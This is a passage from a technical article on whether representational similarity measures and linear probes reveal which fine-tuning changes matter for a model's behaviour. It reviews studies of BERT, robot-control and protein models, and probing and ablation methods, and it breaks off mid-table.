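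Some of the deep changes may also have carried existing information upwards. If syntax is easiest to read in BERT's middle layers, a parser that reads the top layer needs the layers in between to preserve that information. Researchers could test this by keeping BERT frozen and letting the parser read every layer. If the parser then did as well as the fine-tuned model, this explanation would be much more plausible. If it still did worse, BERT probably had to compute something new.

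Probes could still read grammatical information from the MNLI and SQuAD models, although studies of the models' errors suggested that they often didn't use it. Merchant and colleagues therefore favour the second explanation for the shortcuts, that the knowledge remained but the models didn't always use it. They did not remove the grammatical information to see whether the answers changed, so their explanation remains an inference.

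### How much the agreement proves

RSA, freezing and truncation all give the same order of tasks, from MNLI to SQuAD to parsing. This is encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of three items would agree by chance one time in six. The agreement is also only a correlation between layer profiles. A harder task might cause more change throughout the network and also need more trainable layers, without each layer's change being important. Li and colleagues later tested this more directly by comparing change and causal importance component by component.

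Merchant and colleagues always froze layers from the bottom up. This can show that changes in the lower layers were unnecessary, but not that the changes had to happen at the top. To test that, they would have needed to freeze the top layers and let the lower ones adapt. The truncated models suggest that adapting only the lower layers might have worked. A BERT cut down to its bottom three layers did about as well on MNLI as the full model, even though those layers barely changed when all twelve were available. Fine-tuning may change the layers near the output because they are easier to change, even when changing other layers could also work.

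The same design makes the parsing result harder to interpret. Each additional frozen layer leaves fewer layers to train, so performance might fall because too little of the model can adapt rather than because a particular lower layer must change. Freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere in the network would have helped to separate these explanations.

Later layers can also compensate for frozen ones, so a finished model may depend on a change that wasn't needed to learn the task. If training rotates the toy network's hidden state a quarter turn and adjusts the readout to match, restoring the old hidden state lowers accuracy to 50%. Retraining with the hidden layer frozen would have kept accuracy at 100%.

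The SQuAD model's upper layers may also rely on slight changes in the lower layers, even though another model learned the task without them. Resetting the lower layers of the finished model, with no retraining, would have tested this. Truncation doesn't test it, because it also involves retraining.

### Late-layer change in robot and protein models

Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues reported similar layer profiles in very different models in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned protein-sequence models to predict properties such as brightness and solubility. In nearly all of the models, the early layers stayed close to the pretrained version, as measured by CKA, and the middle and late layers changed more. The details varied between model families. When the researchers compared two fine-tuning methods, the two resulting versions of Ankh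 Base differed most in their early and middle layers and converged towards the end. The study did not use ablation to test which of the changes mattered.

Grant and colleagues found differences in the late layers of two robot-control models from the same family, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. The cosine similarity of their average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and between 0.917 and 0.938 at layer 31. Both models had already been fine-tuned for robot control, so this is not a comparison with the original language model. Averages can also hide changes in how inputs are arranged. One model outputs movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. Versions with the same output format but different training tasks were more alike at layer 31, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992. This fits the observation from BERT that the form of the output strongly affects the last layer.

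In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the changes in the late layers were needed. They turned a 24-layer vision-language model into a robot controller. After ordinary fine-tuning, the CKA between its text representations and the original ones fell with depth, reaching 0.34 at layer 24. They then repeated the training with a penalty for moving the image and text activations away from their original values.

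| Training | Average success, LIBERO-PRO | Average success, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Original model frozen, only the action output trained | 43.1% | 59.9% |

Both benchmarks test robots in altered conditions, such as scenes with objects in new positions. With the penalty, CKA averaged 0.95 across the layers and the robots succeeded more often. Most of the change in text geometry was therefore unnecessary, and some of it was probably harmful. Other ways of limiting the training, such as a lower learning rate, helped much less or made the results worse, so limiting the training does not by itself explain the benefit.

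The frozen model's poor results confirm that some adaptation was essential. A linear probe predicted the direction of the robot's next movement with 43.8% accuracy from the frozen model and 70.7% from the penalised one. The adaptation therefore included a large gain in information relevant to the task, even though average CKA was high.

*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) describes a method similar to truncation for robot-control models, which uses CKA to find neighbouring layers with very similar representations and removes the redundant ones. Fine-tuning then brought the smaller models back to competitive performance. As with BERT, the result is about what a model can do with fewer layers after retraining.

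Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared changes in representation with the results of ablation in two robot-control models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They averaged CKA over layers, so their results are not evidence for or against the late-layer pattern, but they did calculate it separately for text and images. In π0.5, the text representations had changed more than the image representations. Yet when they stopped the model from attending to text while it generated actions, its success rate stayed between 96.5% and 99.0% on three of four task sets. On the fourth, which had longer tasks, it fell from 93.5% to 39.0%. Blocking images at the same stage reduced the success rate to 4% or less on all four.

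OpenVLA showed the reverse. Its image representations had changed more, but blocking text reduced success to zero on every task set, while blocking images left it between 1% and 44%. These ablations measure what the finished models depend on, so they don't rule out that the changes mattered. But the models did not rely most on the type of input whose representation had changed most when choosing an action.

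## Does a larger geometric change mean a larger change in behaviour?

The layers that change most during fine-tuning, according to a similarity measure, may not account for most of the new behaviour. In the toy network, a larger geometric change does not always mean a larger change in behaviour. The table compares the base network with its three altered versions.

| Change | Linear CKA with base | RSA with base | Accuracy |
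|---|---|---|---|
| A: shrinks the first coordinate from 10u to u | 0.71 | 0.51 | 100% |
| B: deletes v | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| C: makes the readout take u instead of v | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The base network's hidden state is (10u, v). Over the four inputs, the squares of the first coordinate add up to 400 and those of the second to 4, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. After change A, both sums are 4. Multiplying each old coordinate by its new version and adding up gives 40 and 4, so

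CKA = (40² + 4²) / (√(400² + 4²) · √(4² + 4²)) = 0.71.

After change B the second coordinate is always zero, and

CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) · 400) = 0.99995.

For RSA, the six cosines in the base network are 0.98, −0.98, −1, −1, −0.98 and 0.98. Change A turns them into 0, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 0, and their correlation with the base values is 0.51. Change B turns them into 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 and 1. Each is within 0.02 of its base value, so the correlation is almost exactly 1.

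Deleting u instead of v would leave accuracy at 100% and lower CKA to 0.01. Ranking the two deletions by CKA would therefore get the order of their effects on accuracy backwards. The example is contrived, because u has 100 times the variance of v and the task doesn't need it. Its practical importance depends on how often real networks resemble it.

### One function, many geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network has to change its geometry without changing its function. Their main case is a network with two layers of weights and no other operations, which turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. Its hidden state is W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁ and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

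W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before. But the hidden state is now QW₁x, and unless Q is a rotation or reflection, the similarities between inputs will generally differ. Change A is an example. Its Q shrinks the first coordinate to a tenth, and the readout needs no adjustment because it gives that coordinate no weight.

A network can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as the toy network carries u. Braun and colleagues derived every set of weights that solves a given task with the lowest possible error, then sorted the solutions by their geometry. In the solutions they call task-agnostic, the table of similarities depends on the network's particular weights, whereas in task-specific solutions the training data determine the table completely. One family of task-specific solutions minimises the sum of squared weights, and another minimises the sum of squared hidden activations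 and squared readout weights.

They then let networks move at random among solutions. The RSA correlation between two networks fluctuated unpredictably when at least one was task-agnostic, whether or not they computed the same function, but stayed steady when both were task-specific. Networks from different task-specific families were imperfectly similar even when they computed the same function.

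Something similar is possible in a nonlinear network. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. In another test, they made only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing connections, and could still make the similarity table unrelated to the task.

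Nobody expects fine-tuning to draw elephants, and the same theory helps to explain why. Suppose small random errors disturb the weights. Errors in the readout weights do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer do more damage when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the inputs. The solutions that tolerate such noise best are therefore the ones that minimise this sum, and their geometry is task-specific. In the toy network, an error of more than 0.1 in the readout's weight on the first coordinate is enough to produce wrong answers, because that coordinate is always 10 or −10. After change A the error has to exceed 1. Noise in the inputs has no such effect on geometry, since the resulting loss depends only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how the network divides the work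 between its layers.

Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favour economical solutions like this. Their digit classifier, which they trained from small initial weights, started out with a task-specific geometry. When they added superfluous units to such networks or rescaled their weights, noise in the parameters raised the test error faster.

Networks in the same task-specific family that compute the same function have matching similarity tables, which restores part of the link between geometry and function. But a table that has changed twice as much doesn't necessarily belong to a function that has changed twice as much. Networks with matching tables can also compute different functions. For example, swapping two output labels changes what a network does but not the hidden geometry of the smallest-weight solution. A model may also be some way from a smallest-weight solution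 after a short fine-tuning run.

### Small scores and large losses

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether similarity measures respond to damage in a language model. They removed principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with the directions of least variation. After each step, they trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

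They counted a difference as noticeable if it exceeded the average distance between BERT models that differed only in random seed. The table gives the point at which each measure first exceeded that distance. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the layer's output.

| Measure | Components removed before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
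|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA rose above the noise floor. As in the toy network, this happened because CKA is barely sensitive to the low-variance direction.

PWCCA does best in this test but has the opposite fault. It places layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of a second BERT, with a different seed, than from any other layer of the first BERT. A measure that is more sensitive to the random seed than to several layers of processing will often show a large change when behaviour has barely changed.

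Ding and colleagues removed the components artificially, and probe accuracy isn't the same as the model's own behaviour. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives a case from ordinary training, using models that learn to label the parts of an image and then learn new classes. With two training methods meant to protect old knowledge, CKA showed only a minor change in the later part of the network, but stitching, which tests whether the old readout still works with the new activations, indicated a severe loss.

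Separately trained language models can have similar geometry and still give different answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and calculated CKA for every pair. CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. It was also higher on hard problems, which at most four models solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.897 against 0.830). Two models of about 70 billion parameters fitted the pattern. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with CKA at 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

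The comparison by answers is weaker evidence than it looks because its two groups contained different numbers of problems. Usama and Chang used the ordinary formula for linear CKA, which tends to give higher scores when a layer has more units than there are inputs. The hard and easy groups were similar in size (201 and 224), so this bias is less likely to explain the difference between them. Usama and Chang also found a higher CKA between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), which shows that a high score can come from the architecture and inputs without any learning. However, they compared different models, and two checkpoints of one model have much more in common to begin with.

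### Large scores and no loss

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that the opposite error is also easy to produce. Take a set of activations and move some of the points a long way in one direction, leaving the others where they were. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D,

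where ρ is the proportion of points that stayed put, m is their average position, s is the average squared length of all the original activations, and D is the participation ratio. The readout may be quite unaffected, either because it ignores that direction or because the points moved further onto the side where they already were.

In the toy network, if we add a large number to the second coordinate whenever v is +1, every answer stays right, because the readout takes the sign of that coordinate. Half the points move, so the first factor is 1. The average position of the unmoved points is (0, −1), the average squared length is 101 and the participation ratio is 1.02. CKA therefore falls towards 0.01, about as low as it would be if the network had lost u entirely.

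Moving a single point far from the rest can make CKA collapse. Because CKA first subtracts the average position, moving one of 10,000 points is equivalent to leaving it in place and moving the other 9,999 the opposite way. The proportion that stayed put is then 0.0001, which makes the first factor about 0.0001 too. Davari and colleagues also devised a way to raise or lower the CKA between networks while keeping their outputs nearly the same. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the method could produce scores chosen in advance for several layers.

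Such manipulations are deliberate, and fine-tuning does not normally optimise for a particular CKA, but the representations of whole groups of inputs do shift during training. For example, one would expect a classifier to learn to separate two classes more widely, and this can lower CKA considerably after accuracy has stopped improving. A researcher can check for this by removing the inputs with the largest activations and seeing whether the score changes.

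### How well scores track behaviour across many models

The scores could still be right most of the time despite individual failures. Ding and colleagues tested this by collecting sets of representations, taking the best-performing one in each set as the reference, and measuring how much each of the others differed from it in geometry and in performance. The table gives the rank correlations between these two differences. A value of 1 would mean that a larger geometric difference always went with a larger difference in performance.

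| What varied between the BERT models | Performance measure | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and components removed | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model's accuracy where word overlap misleads | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
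| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlations near 0.9 come from comparing layers at different depths, whose representations differ greatly, and from probes rather than the model's own answers. The row for fine-tuning seeds is closest to a comparison of checkpoints. Its 100 models all started from the same BERT and learned the same task, MNLI, about equally well. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs that share many words but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Geometry predicted these differences moderately well, even though Ding and colleagues measured it on ordinary MNLI pairs. A similarity score can therefore give some warning of trouble on inputs that nobody has tested.

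In the last two rows, the size of the geometric change barely predicts the change in behaviour. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on these tests, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together. For image classifiers that differed only in their training seed, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

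Part of the drop from 0.9 may come from the switch from probes to the model's own performance. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, examined this directly by removing groups of units from image classifiers. They tested how well each similarity measure tracked what a linear decoder could still recover and how well it tracked the damaged network's performance. Every measure was more sensitive to the decodable information than to network performance. Procrustes and CKA did better than versions of CCA on average, but their advantage was smaller for network performance.

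The broadest test is the benchmark *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which applies 24 similarity measures to 14 kinds of network and seven datasets. Two of its six tests concern behaviour. Both use ten models that differ only in their random seed. One correlates the geometric difference between each pair of models with their difference in accuracy, and the other with the difference in the probabilities they assign to each answer. The table gives some of the results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier. Jaccard similarity measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

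| Measure | BERT: accuracy | BERT: individual outputs | ResNet18: accuracy | ResNet18: individual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |

For BERT, these measures are only weakly related to differences in accuracy but more closely related to differences in the models' answers. Two models can be equally accurate but misclassify different reviews, so a test against accuracy alone understates how closely geometry is related to behaviour. The correlations are still modest, and ten models provide only 45 pairs.

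No measure ranked first for every type of network. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. How the data was prepared also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether the researcher first scales the matrices to the same size, had correlations of 0.63 and −0.18 with the differences in output between the same graph networks.

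Geometric similarity has matched behaviour better when the networks compared were more varied. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images to check whether pairs with similar geometry also made similar decisions and mistakes. Linear CKA and Procrustes agreed best with behaviour. Linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience and uses one network's activations to predict another's, agreed only moderately. However, the collection included networks with random weights, and telling a trained network from an untrained one is much easier than telling which of two fine-tuning runs changed a model more. The decisions also came from new linear readouts trained on each network's activations, so they reflect what a linear readout can extract from the representation.

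The evidence linking geometric change to behavioural change is weaker for language models. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* reports that models trained on an artificial language did not always make similar predictions when their representations were similar. The result varied with the choice of representation.

### The layers that change and the layers that matter

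Most of this evidence compares whole models, but someone who has fine-tuned a model usually wants to compare its layers to find out which produced the new behaviour. Li and colleagues studied this problem by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation between English and French.

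They measured change in three ways. For each attention head, they calculated how far fine-tuning had shifted its distribution of attention over the preceding tokens, then averaged the shifts by layer. They used the logit lens to see how well each layer's activations predicted the right output, and CKA to compare the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. Attention changed in many layers, in patterns that differed between models and tasks. It changed far more in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B. The logit lens and CKA both showed most of the change in the later layers, with the lowest CKA scores in roughly the last tenth of the network.

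They measured importance with edge attribution patching, the gradient method that estimates the effect of corrupting each connection. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and summed their scores by layer. These connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the model's performance in the settings they tested, so the scores do identify connections the model relies on.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest importance scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance". They base this on side-by-side plots of the two profiles and a comparison of entropies, and give no correlation coefficient for it in the main text or appendices. They do report coefficients for other questions, such as whether the importance scores depend on which word replaces the deleted ones (they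 mostly don't, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.72).

The entropy is a number from 0 to 1 that is high when a quantity is spread evenly over the layers and low when a few layers have most of it. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for importance and was consistently higher for attention change. Importance is therefore more concentrated than change, but the two could still peak in the same layers. For example, if four layers account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the change, and for 90%, 7%, 2% and 1% of the importance, the entropies are 0.92 and 0.29, yet the layers rank in the same order. The plots support the claim better than the entropies do, and a rank correlation for each of the 24 fine-tuned models would have shown how weak the relationship is.

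A more basic difficulty is that the importance scores measure what the fine-tuned model depends on, not what fine-tuning changed. A layer that was already essential in the base model, and that fine-tuning left unchanged, will score high on importance and low on change, but this is not evidence that large changes are harmless.

The layers that changed greatly and scored low are more relevant, but corrupting the input may hide their contribution. For sentiment, the corrupted input is the same sentence without its most emotional words, so connections that carry the emotional content score high. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to reply with a bare label, or to copy a short answer from the passage and stop. Activations that produce this format would be much the same with or without the emotional words, so they would score low however much the model's performance depended on them. Learning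 the format could be a large part of what the models learned. Fine-tuning on SQuAD multiplied Llama-3.2-1B's score on that task by about five, and better reading seems unlikely to explain all of that gain.

Li and colleagues' freezing experiment tests the effect of changes by preventing them, but they chose which components to freeze by importance, not by how much the components had changed. The study shows that how much each component changed is a poor guide to which components a fine-tuned model depends on. It remains open whether it is also a poor guide to which changes produced the new behaviour.

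### What defenders of geometry can reply

Choosing a better measure doesn't fully solve this problem. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance, which avoided the worst failures of both CKA and PWCCA. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter measures, which allow less freedom in aligning two representations, were better at separating families of vision models. But in the toy network, Procrustes distance is 18 for the harmless change A and 2 for the ruinous change B, and scaling the matrices to the same size doesn't alter the order. CCA does rank the two changes correctly, with a perfect score of 1 after change A and 0.5 after change B. However, it would also give 0.5 if the network lost u and kept v, so the score doesn't show whether the readout needed what was lost.

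A stricter definition of similarity does not remove the problem either. Almudévar and Ortega found pairs of representations that were functionally similar but had low representational similarity, whether they allowed the map between the two to be a rotation, a rotation with scaling, or any linear map with an offset.

A better response is to match the measure to the readout. If a readout gives its output by taking the weighted sum w · h, then a change in the hidden state alters the output by

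w · (h_changed − h_base).

Only the part of the change along w counts. This part is zero on every input for change A, and it exactly cancels v for change B. *Quantifying Task-relevant Similarities in Representations Using Decision Variable Correlations* proposes a similar measure, which decodes a decision from each network for every image and correlates the decisions instead of comparing the full geometry. The framework of Harvey and colleagues also allows a similar approach, which is to measure agreement on one chosen target.

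This reply works, but it loses much of the appeal of geometric comparison, because the researcher has to name a task or use the model's later layers to find out which directions affect behaviour. In a deep network, w becomes a gradient, and the formula gives the same estimate that attribution patching would give for swapping activations between the two checkpoints. The formula still misses change C, where the readout changes while the hidden state stays the same.

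Other defenders make a smaller claim, that similarity scores help researchers decide where to look. Merchant and colleagues used RSA this way with BERT, and Touchent and de la Clergerie used CKA to identify the low layers of their biomedical model as worth examining. Both groups then used freezing experiments to confirm that change in those places had mattered. On this view, it does little harm if some of the places turn out to be unimportant, because the follow-up experiment will reveal it.

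If an update removes a low-variance direction that the model uses to recognise emergencies, CKA may not detect the change, and nobody will run the follow-up. It helps to use two measures with different weaknesses, such as CKA and a version of CCA, and to compare every score with a noise floor. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. A score of 0.95 could indicate a large change if two runs with different seeds typically reach 0.99, or no change if they typically reach 0.94.

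### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would measure the size of each layer's change and the behavioural effect of undoing it. For every layer of a fine-tuned model, a researcher would use several similarity measures to compare what the layer adds to the residual stream before and after fine-tuning. They would then restore the base model's version of that contribution, leave everything else alone, and record how far the model's log probabilities moved back towards the base model's. The result for each model would be a rank correlation across layers between the size of the change and the effect of undoing it.

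Layers near the output often change most, and undoing their changes may have a large effect because no later layer can compensate, so the correlation should be calculated among layers at similar depths in many models. The test should also include deliberate changes with known effects, such as inserting a matrix Q followed by its inverse Q⁻¹, which alters the geometry between them but preserves the output, and removing a low-variance direction that the task needs. Repeating the fine-tuning with each layer frozen in turn would show whether the model could learn the task without the changes that had the largest effects.

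The closest existing result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found no obvious link between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much the network's performance dropped when they were reset. However, they trained from random weights and measured the change in weights rather than in geometry. The patching part of the experiment would take little computing time. Li and colleagues ran their whole study in about 14 hours on a single graphics processor, and the 24 models they fine-tuned would be enough for a first answer. If the correlation stayed high within each band of depth, it would be reasonable to use the size of a geometric change to judge its importance. If it were near zero, similarity scores could still show whether a model had changed, but not which changes mattered for its behaviour.

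## Does readable information show what the model uses?

Probe accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the model has become worse at something. In the toy network, taking a fall in accuracy to mean that it has, and steady accuracy to mean that it hasn't, gives the right answer after change B, which deletes v, but the wrong answer after change C, which makes the readout take u. The table gives the accuracy of new linear probes for each version, and for another case in which training deletes u instead.

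| Network | Probe for v | Probe for u | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After change B | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| After change C | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| u deleted instead | 100% | 50% | 100% |

After change B, the probe for v and the network both fail because they depend on the coordinate that was removed. After change C, the probe still recovers v every time, but the network gets half its answers wrong. Deleting u produces a false alarm, because a probe's accuracy falls to chance while the network's behaviour stays the same.

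A probe's failure can be stronger evidence than its success. After change B, the hidden state is identical for both values of v, so no readout could recover v from it. A successful probe shows only that some readout could recover the property, and the network may use a different readout.

### Information the task never called for

Researchers began testing this systematically around 2020. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on MNLI, the sentence-pair task that Merchant and colleagues also used, but selected the training pairs so that a chosen property couldn't help with the task. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000, so tense never varied. They trained other networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both kinds of network for tense on new sentences.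 They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

The table gives probe accuracy for one of their designs, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

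In four network designs that predate transformers, holding a property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started one of these designs from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense had varied.

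If tense never varies in the data, training gives a network no reason to encode it or to discard it. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also tested a property that varied at random. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and half the strings had a c inserted somewhere after the first letter. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about the c, which suggests that a large model can hold a good deal of information that its task doesn't need.

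Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared what probes could read from groups of units in four image classifiers with the effect of removing those units. For each image class, they divided the units in each layer into 16 equal-sized groups, based on how much more the units responded to that class than to others (their selectivity) and how active they were overall. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

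Probes did best on the groups of units that responded most selectively to the class, and also on those that responded selectively to everything else. But zeroing did the most damage in the group that was both highly selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of the classifier AlexNet, zeroing that group lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places in the model's ranking. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 other groups mattered too. Zeroing a highly active unit changes its value more than zeroing a less active one, so the size of that change may partly explain the damage.

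### Amnesic probing

Zeroing units is an imprecise way to test whether a model uses a property, because the information may be spread over many units that also do other things. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed the information about the property and measured the effect on the model's output.

They used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had developed in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The procedure starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads a single direction, the procedure removes that direction from the activations, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A new probe may still succeed by using another direction, so the procedure trains one on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and continues until no new linear probe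 does better than always guessing the most common label. Suppose the toy network's hidden state were (10u, v, v) and the first probe read only the second coordinate. The first round would leave (10u, 0, v), from which a second probe could still recover v, and the second round would leave (10u, 0, 0).

Each round removes all of the probe's directions, and a probe for a property with many labels has many. Removing labels for grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's last layer, and a model might well fail after losing any 738 directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. They count a property as used only if removing it does more damage than the control.

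The measure of damage was the fall in BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Accuracy started at 94% because, in this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (guessing) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
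| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the boundaries of phrases about 25 points more accurately than guessing, yet removing the information about these boundaries did not make BERT less accurate at filling in hidden words. Removing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, and in some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Accuracy on nouns fell much less, from 43% to 34%.

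Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage (p = 0.87). Later researchers tend to cite this result, but it is weaker than the phrase-boundary result. The damage in the table follows exactly the order of the number of directions removed, so it partly measures how much of the layer was removed. Subtracting the damage done by the random control raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.6, or about 0.3 in the version with hidden words. Six properties are too few to establish any of these figures. The removal method is also in some doubt, because *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that it sometimes harmed a model less than random removal did. Newer methods avoided this problem.

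A finding that a property is "not used" also applies only to the layer tested. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT used phrase boundaries only before the last layer, and removing this information from the middle layers made its predictions of hidden words somewhat worse. The layers where a property mattered were not always those where probes read it best. When the words to be predicted were hidden, removing part of speech worsened predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the top of the network.

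### Counting shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a sharper mismatch between readable information and the information the model uses, this time in a vision transformer. Such a model divides a picture into patches, represents each as a token, and computes its answer from an extra classification token. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. They copied activations between pictures with different counts and, separately, trained linear probes to read the count.

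In one experiment, a model counted the shapes in pictures. One picture showed a square and a rectangle, and another showed only the square. Copying the square's token from the first picture to the second in the middle layers changed the model's answer from one to two, even though both pictures contain the square. Probes could recover the count from such tokens only poorly in those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer affected the answer. For the classification token, probe accuracy passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

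The final-layer result is partly due to the model's design, because nothing in a shape's token can reach the classification token after the last attention step, however readable it is. The middle-layer result is more surprising. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in those layers is still carrying signals about the count from the shapes to the classification token, and that these signals overwrite what the token already holds. Someone who relied on probes to find where this model counts would have identified the right tokens but looked in the wrong layers.

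### Judging truth

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, after instructing the model to answer factual questions falsely. The probe separated true statements from false ones in the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

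They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing up to 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped as many as 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. The table gives the results for sets of 16.

| How the features were chosen | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 12.1% |
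| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Greatest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% |
| Alignment with the probe combined with how strongly the feature fires | 17.6% |
| At random | 0.8% |

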